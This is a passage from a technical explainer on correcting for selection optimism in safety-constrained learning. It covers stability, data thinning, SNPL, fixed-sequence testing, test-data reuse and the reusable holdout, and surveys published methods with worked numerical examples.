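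Resampling can estimate the optimism that selection introduces. A program draws artificial datasets from the real one, repeats the whole selection on each, and records how much better the winner looks on the artificial data than on the original. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) tests such a correction for medical risk scores, where a researcher reports the best of several candidates. With samples of 150 and 100 candidates, nominal 95% intervals from a simpler resampling method that ignored the selection covered the true value only 70% of the time. Intervals from the selection-aware method covered it 91% to 92% of the time with 1, 5, 20 or 100 candidates. An interval based on cross-validation did equally well.

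A Seldonian algorithm could do the same using only its candidate data, leaving the safety data untouched. The designer wouldn't need to know how many different solutions the search had compared. But the program would have to run the search perhaps a hundred times, which is easy for a linear predictor but infeasible for a language model.

### How closely does the choice follow the data?

As Stensrud's rule implies, a search that picks the same solution from almost every dataset needs little correction. Algorithmic stability, an idea from research on data privacy, is another way to measure how much the chosen solution depends on the data.

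Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, define stability by comparing the search with someone who knows the search method and the distribution of the data, but not the data themselves, and guesses which solution the search will pick. A search is η-stable (eta-stable) if, for nearly every dataset, it is at most e^η times as likely as the guesser to pick any given solution. When η is zero, the data have no influence on the choice.

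Their main theorem uses η to set the margin. If a bound is valid for a solution fixed in advance, computing it with an error probability of δ × e^−η instead of δ makes it valid for the solution that the search picks, apart from a small allowance for the exceptional datasets. At δ = 0.05, an η of 1 corresponds to an inflation factor of 1.27. An inflation factor of 2 corresponds to an η of 4.6, which divides the error probability by about 100.

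An ordinary search has no finite η of this kind, since it always picks the same solution from the same data and may pick a different one after a tiny change. The designer has to make it stable by adding random noise. To choose the best of m options, Zrnic and Jordan add noise to each estimate and take the option with the best noisy score. They then put an interval around that option's original estimate:

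estimate ± z(δ × (1 − ν) × e^−η / 2).

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p, and ν is the share of δ reserved for exceptional datasets. All quantities are in standard errors. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal one. Its scale is 2 × z(δν / (2m)) / η.

These formulas make the trade-off easy to calculate. The next table does so for 100 options, with δ = 0.05 and ν = 0.5.

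| η | Standard deviation of the added noise | Interval extends by | Relative to the ordinary interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Bonferroni, no added noise | 0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

The interval is narrower than Bonferroni's only if η is below 3.9, and the added noise then has a standard deviation of at least 2.6 standard errors, much more than the noise already in the data. The added noise does little harm if one option is far ahead, or if many are about equally good, so that it hardly matters which is chosen. If the best option leads by two standard errors, the added noise will often hide that lead.

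Stability is more useful for searches that proceed in steps, because the η values of the steps add up. A search with 100 steps, each with an η of 0.1, has a total η of at most 10. At δ = 0.05, this corresponds to a factor of about 2.8, however many solutions the search could have reached. Stability is therefore one of the few ways to calculate a margin for a continuous search without counting candidates.

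Zrnic and Jordan built a stable version of the lasso, a regression method that discards less useful variables, and compared it with splitting the data, choosing the split so that both methods gave equally wide intervals. With 50 records and 50 to 200 variables, the stable version generally selected fewer irrelevant variables, especially when η was large and the real effects were strong. This version also works when records depend on one another, such as those of students in the same class, where splitting can't produce two independent parts. The designer still needs a valid interval for a fixed solution in that case.

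To set the noise, the designer needs to know how variable the estimates are and how each step of the search uses them. Doubling needs neither, and it works with an existing optimiser that nobody can modify.

### Widening an interval or moving its centre

In *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024) question the whole approach of correcting for selection by widening the interval, which they call "infer-and-widen". The widened interval is still centred on the selected estimate, which is usually too favourable. It must therefore be wide enough to reach the truth from that centre, and because it is symmetric, it extends just as far in the direction where the truth is unlikely to be.

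Their main alternative is data fission, which splits the information in each observation instead of assigning whole observations to one part or the other. For normally distributed estimates, it has a particularly simple version called data thinning. The program draws random noise with the same standard deviation as the estimate's error, then adds it to the estimate to get one value for the search and subtracts it to get another for the interval. If a measured gap is 0.020 and the noise is 0.006, the search uses 0.026 and the interval uses 0.014. The errors of these two values are independent, so luck that influenced the search doesn't carry over to the interval. Each value is 1.41 times as noisy as the original, as if each came from half of the records. *Data fission* (2021) therefore describes the normal case as a continuous counterpart of data splitting.

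Perry and colleagues compared data fission with Zrnic and Jordan's method in a search for the largest of 100 estimates, all with a true value of zero and a standard error of 1. The search added Laplace noise with a variance of either 0.33 or 3, and both methods used the same selection. At 95% coverage, the data fission intervals were narrower on average than Zrnic and Jordan's at every noise level and every number of estimates tested.

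The stability formula's loose mathematics doesn't fully explain why data fission gave narrower intervals. The formula's intervals do extend about 6.3 and 4.0 standard errors at these two noise levels, both wider than Bonferroni's 3.5. But across 1,000 simulated datasets for each noise level, data fission also gave narrower intervals than an "oracle" that Perry and colleagues calculated. The oracle is the narrowest interval centred on the selected estimate that still has the right coverage, and it can't be used in practice because it requires the true values.

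If we assume normal noise instead, we can calculate the widths directly. The table is for 100 options with equal true values, and each figure is how many standard errors a 95% interval extends.

| Share of the information used for the search | Best possible widened interval | Data thinning |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Thinning outperforms the alternatives when it keeps at least half of the information for the interval. When it keeps only a quarter, it does worse than both the ideal widened interval and a plain Bonferroni correction without noise.

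The finding is more limited than the paper's title might suggest. In two further tests, one on picking the variable most closely related to an outcome and one on the lasso, the oracle interval was the narrowest. But the widened intervals that a researcher could actually compute were often much wider than the alternatives.

A safety test differs from these intervals because it uses only an upper bound. Adding width to an upper bound is the same as moving its centre, so half of the objection no longer applies. In the earlier example, 100 solutions have the same g and the search picks the one with the lowest estimate. A Bonferroni bound computed on all the data is then on average 0.8 standard errors above the true g, because the optimism of 2.5 cancels most of the width of 3.3. With an equal data split, the bound on the safety data is on average 2.3 standard errors above the true g. If one solution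 is far better than the rest, there is no optimism to cancel, so the Bonferroni bound is on average 3.3 standard errors above the true g, while the split bound is still 2.3 above it. The full-data correction therefore works better than the split when there are many good solutions, but worse when there is only one.

Average coverage also hides how often intervals fail when the search picks a wrong option. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulate a case where one option is four standard errors better than all the others. The search picks a wrong one in about 9% of datasets. Bonferroni intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contain the selected option's true value in 98.3% of all datasets, but in only 81.1% of those where the search picked a wrong one. Ordinary intervals contain it in 85.2% of all datasets and in none of those where the search picked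 a wrong one. Neufeld and colleagues remark that someone using the Bonferroni method can be wrong about both which option is best and how good it is. An interval from independent data keeps its coverage even in the datasets where the search picked a wrong option.

A Seldonian algorithm already has independent data for its final check, so Perry and colleagues' results support keeping the safety test but offer little help in deciding how much to widen the interval during the search. Thinning could replace splitting whole records where some records are too rare to divide, such as those of the few patients with a particular complication, but it requires the variance of the estimates. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out that both the Gaussian version and the one for a common type of count data depend on a known scale parameter.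 If the program assumes too small a variance, the two values it produces remain positively correlated and the final interval partly reflects the search's luck, a risk that splitting whole records avoids.

### Learning and certifying on the same data

SNPL, short for safe noisy policy learning, uses stability to avoid splitting the data at all. Cho and colleagues designed it for companies that choose among thousands of policies using an experiment with small effects. The user names an outcome to improve and one or more "guardrail" outcomes that must not get worse by more than a stated amount. The algorithm then works as follows:

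1. It computes a lower bound on every guardrail for each policy on the list, adds Laplace noise to the lowest of them, and compares the result with a noisy threshold near zero. It keeps the policies that pass, up to a maximum number.
2. It recomputes the bounds for the remaining policies on the same data, without noise but with a stricter error probability.
3. Among the policies whose bounds are all above zero, it returns the one with the best estimate for the main outcome. If there are none, it returns the current policy.

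The stricter error probability in the second step is

δ′ = (δ − s) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε × √(n × ln(2/s) / 2)),

where n is the number of observations, s is a small part of δ, and ε measures how much one observation can affect the first step. Cho and colleagues set ε = 0.1/√n, so n cancels out. With δ = 0.1, the best choice of s gives a δ′ of about 0.08, so using the data twice costs very little.

Most of the saving comes from the shorter list. The main experiment had two guardrails and 2,949 policies for deciding which customers should receive text messages, and SNPL kept at most ten of those policies. Dividing δ′ among ten policies and two guardrails gives a normal multiplier of about 2.6, compared with about 4.1 for a Bonferroni correction over the full list.

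The data came from a randomised trial at a large technology company, with about 13,000 observations available for choosing a policy. The new policy had to keep customer retention at least as high as before, and its cost could rise by at most 50%. Cho and colleagues drew 300 datasets of each size from these observations and compared SNPL with a Bonferroni correction and with three data splits, which used 25%, 50% or 75% of the observations for the search. With 12,000 observations and bounds that hold for any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs, while no other method did so in more than 34%. SNPL's average improvement was 150% higher than the next best method's, and none of its policies broke a guardrail.

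The advantage was smaller with the narrower bounds that rely on a normal approximation. At 1,000 observations, SNPL returned a policy about 50% more often than the next best method. At 4,000, the Bonferroni correction gave a larger average improvement, because it could choose from the whole list.

However, the first step of SNPL probably doesn't do much learning. All outcomes lie between 0 and 1, but with the published settings and 12,000 observations, the formula gives the noise on each policy's bound a scale of at least 29. Differences between policies would have almost no effect against noise that large. If the program follows the formula, SNPL in effect picks ten roughly random policies from near the start of the list and tests them properly.

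That could still work well on the text-message data. The company had used most of its 1.2 million observations to build the list, choosing policies with good trade-offs between retention and cost, so any ten of them might well include a safe one. It would also explain the results on synthetic data with clearer differences between policies, where SNPL did badly:

| Policies on the list | SNPL | Bonferroni | Split, 25% for the search | Split, 50% for the search |
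|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 19% | 63% | 47% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 54% | 51% | 38% |
| 2,500 | 20% | 54% | 51% | 40% |

The figures show how often each method returned a new policy. Cho and colleagues present SNPL as a method for large lists and small effects, and they included this test to show its limits. But a company that draws ten policies at random before looking at the data needs no noise or stability correction. Testing this simple alternative would show how much of the gain on the text-message data comes from stability.

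Unlike a doubled interval, SNPL needs a finite list of policies, known probabilities of receiving each treatment, and a limit on how much any one observation can change a bound. A search over a predictor's weights has no finite list of policies. A designer could first build one from separate data, as the company did, but this brings back the data split that SNPL was meant to avoid.

### Aiming for the later test

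All these corrections estimate how optimistic a bound might be, but the chance that a solution will pass the safety test is more useful for the search in a Seldonian algorithm. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) build this chance into the search.

The problem is to assign treatments to people better than the current policy does, and to show on separate test data that the improvement is real. The test divides the estimated improvement by its standard error to get a z-score, and accepts the policy if the score is above a threshold, which is 1.64 at δ = 0.05. For large samples, the z-score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1, so a policy needs an expected z-score of 2.93 for a 90% chance of passing. This is equivalent to making the confidence interval 1.8 times as wide, if one knows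 the policy's true improvement and standard error.

Bastani and colleagues let the user choose from a calculated range of policies rather than fixing the factor. The range runs from the policy with the largest expected improvement to the one with the highest expected z-score. The latter is the most certain policy, and it stays close to the current one, making a small change for everyone who could benefit. Larger changes rely on fewer comparable cases in the test data, so their estimated effects are less precise. In extreme cases, the expected z-score of the policy with the largest expected improvement can fall towards zero as the number of people grows.

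The theory also gives a formula for the highest expected z-score that any policy can reach. If this score is below the threshold, the user knows before the test that every policy would probably fail. If a Seldonian algorithm returned this score along with NSF, the user would know whether to collect more data or change the search.

The calculation uses the personal characteristics of the people in the test data, though not their treatments or outcomes. A Seldonian search normally uses nothing from the test data except the number of records, but adding these characteristics doesn't reveal which policies would do well in the test by chance. The calculation also needs the mean and variance of each person's outcome under each treatment. In practice these come from models fitted to the training data, and a search can exploit errors in the models just as it exploits errors in a sample average. An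 expected z-score of 2.93 on the training data may therefore also be too optimistic.

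## Can testing several candidates replace the margin?

A search that aims for a 90% chance of passing still depends on a single candidate. An algorithm can instead test several candidates on the safety data, some cautious and some ambitious, and return the best one that passes. But every extra test is another chance to accept a bad candidate. As Thomas and colleagues pointed out in 2015, testing two policies on the same data can raise the error rate from δ to 2δ.

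### Certifying each setting

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) presents a general way of doing this for models that have already been trained. Developers can usually still adjust some of a trained model's settings, such as how confident an image classifier must be before it reports an object. For each possible setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the setting breaks the constraint, and keeps the setting only if the data provide strong enough evidence against that hypothesis.

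The strength of the evidence is a p-value. If a setting breaks the constraint, its p-value falls below any number u with probability at most u. For unwanted behaviour measured from 0 to 1, with a limit of α, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p = exp(−2n × (α − average)²)

whenever the average is below α. With 2,000 records, a limit of 0.10 and an average of 0.07, p is 0.027. That is enough to certify a single setting at δ = 0.05. It would not be enough under a Bonferroni correction for five settings, which requires p to be at most 0.01.

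With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that the method certifies satisfies the constraint. The developer can therefore compare the certified settings' performance on the same data and pick any of them.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also use fixed-sequence testing, which does not divide δ. The developer lists the settings in order, usually from the most cautious to the most ambitious, and tests each at the full δ until one fails. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a short proof that this is valid. Because testing stops at the first failure, the method can certify a setting that breaks the constraint only if it also certifies the first such setting on the list. Certifying that first setting requires an error in one particular test, which has a probability of at most δ.

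The order may come from expert knowledge or from separate data, but not from the data used in the tests. A poor order doesn't weaken the guarantee, but an unsafe setting near the top of the list can end the testing before it reaches any good ones. If the best starting point is unclear, the developer can start at several places on the list and divide δ only among the starting points.

Developers already use the method for language-model agents. *When to Forget* (2026) applies it to rules for editing an agent's context, the text the agent works from. The procedure stops at the first rule that fails and returns the last one that passed. If none passed, it leaves the context unchanged.

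### Testing five values of k

The same method works for the inflation factor k. The earlier model has 10,000 records, a 40/60 split, δ = 0.05 and a maximum slack of 0.05, where more slack means less accuracy. The algorithm runs the search five times on the candidate data, with k set to 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. It then tests the candidates on the safety data in that order, each with an ordinary interval at the full δ. It stops at the first failure and returns the last candidate that passed.

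| Candidates tested | Algorithm returns a solution | Average true slack of the returned solution |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 only | 50% | 0.031 |
| k = 2 only | 85% | 0.042 |
| k = 3 only | 97% | 0.049 |
| All five, from k = 3 down to k = 1 | 97% | 0.031 |

Testing all five candidates returns a solution as often as testing the most cautious one alone, and matches the accuracy of k = 1 when that candidate passes. About 0.2% of runs return a solution that breaks the constraint, far below the permitted 5%.

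The guarantee holds only if the algorithm fixes all five candidates and their order before it uses the safety data, and stops at the first failure.

The algorithm returns something if and only if the first candidate passes, so that candidate should be chosen most carefully. Reversing the order, to start with k = 1, would lower the return rate from 97% to 50%. Dividing δ equally among the five candidates would make the order irrelevant but lower the rate to 91%.

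The model overstates the method's performance in one respect, because it assumes that all solutions share the same sampling error. Under that assumption, a cautious candidate always passes if a more ambitious one does. When candidates are less similar, an unlucky failure at k = 2 can stop the algorithm before it tests a candidate at k = 1.5 that would have passed. The return rate stays the same, but the returned solutions have more slack than necessary.

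### Choosing candidates by their chance of passing

*CSPI-MT* tests its cutoffs together instead of in order. A cutoff might be the age from which job seekers receive a different kind of counselling. The method works as follows:

1. On 20% of the data, it estimates how much each possible cutoff would improve on the current one, and how likely that cutoff is to pass a test on the other 80%.
2. It puts the cutoff with the highest estimated chance of passing into a test group.
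3. It considers the cutoffs with at least as large an estimated improvement, starting with those whose estimates are most strongly correlated with the first one's. It adds a cutoff if the predicted lower bounds of the whole group stay above zero, even with the wider intervals that a larger group needs.
4. It tests the group on the remaining 80%, using the same kind of joint correction as SNPL.
5. Among the cutoffs that pass, it returns the one with the largest estimated improvement on all the data. If none passes, it keeps the current cutoff.

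Starting with strongly correlated cutoffs limits how much the intervals must widen. At δ = 0.05, testing five candidates with independent errors makes each interval 41% wider than testing one. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.9, the increase is only about 20%.

CSPI, a simpler version, tests only the cutoff with the highest product of estimated improvement and estimated chance of passing. Suppose one cutoff has an estimated improvement of 0.10 and a 90% chance of passing, and another has 0.20 and 60%. CSPI tests only the second, because its product is 0.12 and the first's is 0.09. CSPI-MT starts with the first and adds the second if the predicted bounds allow it.

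Both versions treat the small-sample estimates as exact when calculating the chance of passing. Under the earlier passing-probability model with a 20/80 split, a cutoff with an estimated 95% chance of passing would pass about 77% of the time, even without selection optimism. Testing several cutoffs makes up for some of this error but doesn't remove it.

The experiments compared CSPI and CSPI-MT with High Confidence Policy Improvement (HCPI), the 2015 method of Thomas and colleagues, adapted to measure improvement over the current policy. They used two synthetic problems with very noisy outcomes and one problem based on a French experiment with 33,797 job seekers. At δ = 0.05, CSPI and CSPI-MT found a better cutoff more than twice as often as HCPI with the t test on the synthetic problems, and 50% more often on the French data. At the strictest error rate, 1%, their average improvement was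 at least four times as large. HCPI with Hoeffding's inequality never found a better cutoff.

The researchers checked the error rate on a third synthetic problem, in which the treatment harmed everyone slightly, so any change was a mistake. Picking the cutoff with the largest estimated improvement, without a test, was wrong more than 80% of the time. CSPI, CSPI-MT and HCPI all stayed below the permitted error rate at each of the 20 levels tried, from 1% to 20%. The paper gives the sample size for this check as 12,000 in one place and 2,000 in another.

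CSPI tests only one candidate and still did far better than HCPI, so much of CSPI-MT's gain over HCPI can't come from testing several. Both CSPI and CSPI-MT use a regression model to remove predictable differences between people from the estimates, which narrows the intervals. Their advantage was largest on the synthetic problems, where this model had the correct form. The extra candidates helped CSPI-MT most on the problem where the treatment had no effect on most people, so a small sample could easily point to the wrong cutoff. HCPI also predicted the test result with an unwidened interval, so the comparison doesn't show how CSPI-MT would do against a search that doubles the interval.

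### Trying again after No Solution Found

Fixed-sequence testing lets the algorithm continue after a success but never after a failure. A user who receives No Solution Found (NSF), raises k and tests the new candidate on the same safety data is continuing after a failure. If ten successive candidates all have g = 0 and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. UMass therefore advises using entirely new safety data after every NSF, and lists better ways to reuse safety data as an open problem.

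New data restores the guarantee for each run, but not for the series as a whole. Over ten runs, each with new data, the probability of accepting at least one bad solution can still be 40%. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for Daedalus, their algorithm for repeatedly improving a policy, whose guarantee applies to each round separately.

Reusing the data is less dangerous if the user learns only whether the candidate passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) studies developers who repeatedly update a model and want to reuse one test set. If each test returns only pass or fail, the developer's possible choices form a tree with two branches at each test. A user who keeps trying candidates until one passes follows a single path, because every earlier candidate failed. The candidate data and the user's decisions therefore determine each candidate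 on that path, and r tests at level δ have a total error probability of at most rδ.

A user who expects to need several attempts can give the first test δ/2, the next δ/4, the next δ/8 and so on, so that the total never exceeds δ. At δ = 0.05, the multipliers for the first three tests are 1.96, 2.24 and 2.50, compared with 1.64 for a single test at the full δ. The user has to adopt this plan before the first test, because testing at the full δ would leave none of δ for a second test. The software must also hide the upper bound from the user, because knowing how narrowly a candidate failed would help them fit the next one to the safety data.

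Often the candidate is fine and there is just too little data. In that case the user can keep the candidate and add new records to the old ones, provided that the test allows for repeated looks. Farzaneh and Simeone describe such tests, which measure evidence with an e-value. For unwanted behaviour between 0 and 1, a suitable e-value is

exp(η × n × (α − average) − η² × n / 8),

where the user fixes η, a positive number, in advance. If the candidate breaks the constraint, the probability that this number *ever* reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however often the user checks. The table compares it with an ordinary Hoeffding test for δ = 0.05 and η = 0.2.

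| Records so far | Slack required by a single Hoeffding test | Slack required when checking after every record |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| 600 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.040 |
| 5,000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |

Repeated checking has almost no downside near the sample size for which η was chosen, here about 600, but a large one far above that size. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a version that tests many settings at once and uses the evidence so far to decide which to test next.

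Reusing test data sometimes does little harm, even without a correction. Daedalus2, a variant of Daedalus, keeps all its test data after changing the policy, although those data have influenced which policies it tries. Thomas and colleagues preferred it because the test set keeps growing, and they expected the bias to be small. On three problems, it wrongly declared less than 0.6% of policies safe, where the user allowed 5%. But its policies improved quickly, so it may have tested few bad candidates near the limit.

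### Limiting what the held-out data reveal

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, shows how much reusing held-out data without correction can overstate accuracy. In its experiment, the training and held-out sets each had 10,000 records with 10,000 random attributes, and labels unrelated to any of them. An analyst selected up to 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined them into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on this task, but the accuracy measured on the held-out data was over 63%.

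Their remedy, the reusable holdout, lets the analyst use the held-out data only through a program. When the analyst asks for an average, the program computes it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two values are close, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that there is no serious overfitting. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out value with some noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the program stops answering.

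The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. In the experiment, the reusable holdout prevented the false discovery and still let the analyst find a good classifier when 20 attributes did predict the label. However, Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and less noise than their proof requires. Even with these smaller values, the reported accuracy could be off by up to 0.04, which is too coarse for a constraint that allows two groups' rates to differ by 0.05.

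Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, replace the fixed threshold with a procedure called Guess and Check. The analyst guesses both an estimate and an interval width, by any method at all, and the program checks the guess on held-out data. It accepts if

|guessed estimate − held-out average| ≤ guessed width − held-out width,

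which means that the interval from the held-out data fits inside the guessed one. Suppose the guess is 0.030 with a width of 0.020, and the held-out data give 0.036 with a width of 0.012. The difference of 0.006 is below 0.008, so the guess stands. With a held-out average of 0.045 it would fail.

A doubled interval could serve as such a guess, even though no theory justifies the factor of two. If the interval is too narrow, the check is likely to reject it. The program then returns the held-out average, rounded to reveal little about the held-out data, and makes all later checks stricter.

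In a version based on Hoeffding's inequality with an overall error probability of 0.05, the held-out interval after 100 correct guesses is 1.7 times as wide as for the first question. If one of the 100 guesses was wrong and the program rounded its answer to the nearest 0.01, the interval is 2.3 times as wide, so one wrong guess adds almost as much width as 100 correct ones.

Rogers and colleagues tested the procedure with up to 40,000 questions, some of them designed to cause overfitting. With at least about 2,000 records, it could answer more questions than a method that used fresh data for each one. It could also answer about a hundred times as many as the best general theory allowed. In one test with 30,000 records, the guessed width grew by 40% after each failure. Only four guesses failed, and the guaranteed width was almost always within a factor of two of the largest real error. However,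 the researchers tuned the methods to this set of questions, so the gains could be smaller on others.

### When one candidate is better

Testing several candidates is most useful when the designer doesn't know how optimistic the search's estimates are, which is also when a fixed k is hardest to choose. The candidates must take little computation to produce, and fixed-sequence testing also needs a sensible order in which to test them. Candidates produced with different values of k can be ordered by k, because a larger k normally gives a safer candidate. For a linear grade predictor, five searches take little more computation than one, so there is little reason to rely on k = 2 alone.

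When safety data is scarce, testing several candidates can require more records than the user has. If the algorithm divides δ equally among five candidates, each needs about twice as many safety records to pass with the same slack as it would at the full δ. Fixed-sequence testing doesn't need the extra records, but it can't return any solution if the safest candidate fails. When only one solution has a realistic chance of passing, the algorithm should test that one at the full δ. It should also test just one when accuracy and the constraint are aligned, because the five searches would then find nearly the same solution.

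Training costs matter more for large models, since testing five values of k would mean training a language model five times. Farzaneh and Simeone consider only settings that can change after training, because even one full run is a major investment. A developer could train one model and vary its caution afterwards, for example with the weight λ that LARA puts on harm when it picks among several answers. Testing five values of λ from highest to lowest would require new answers and new cost scores, but no further training.
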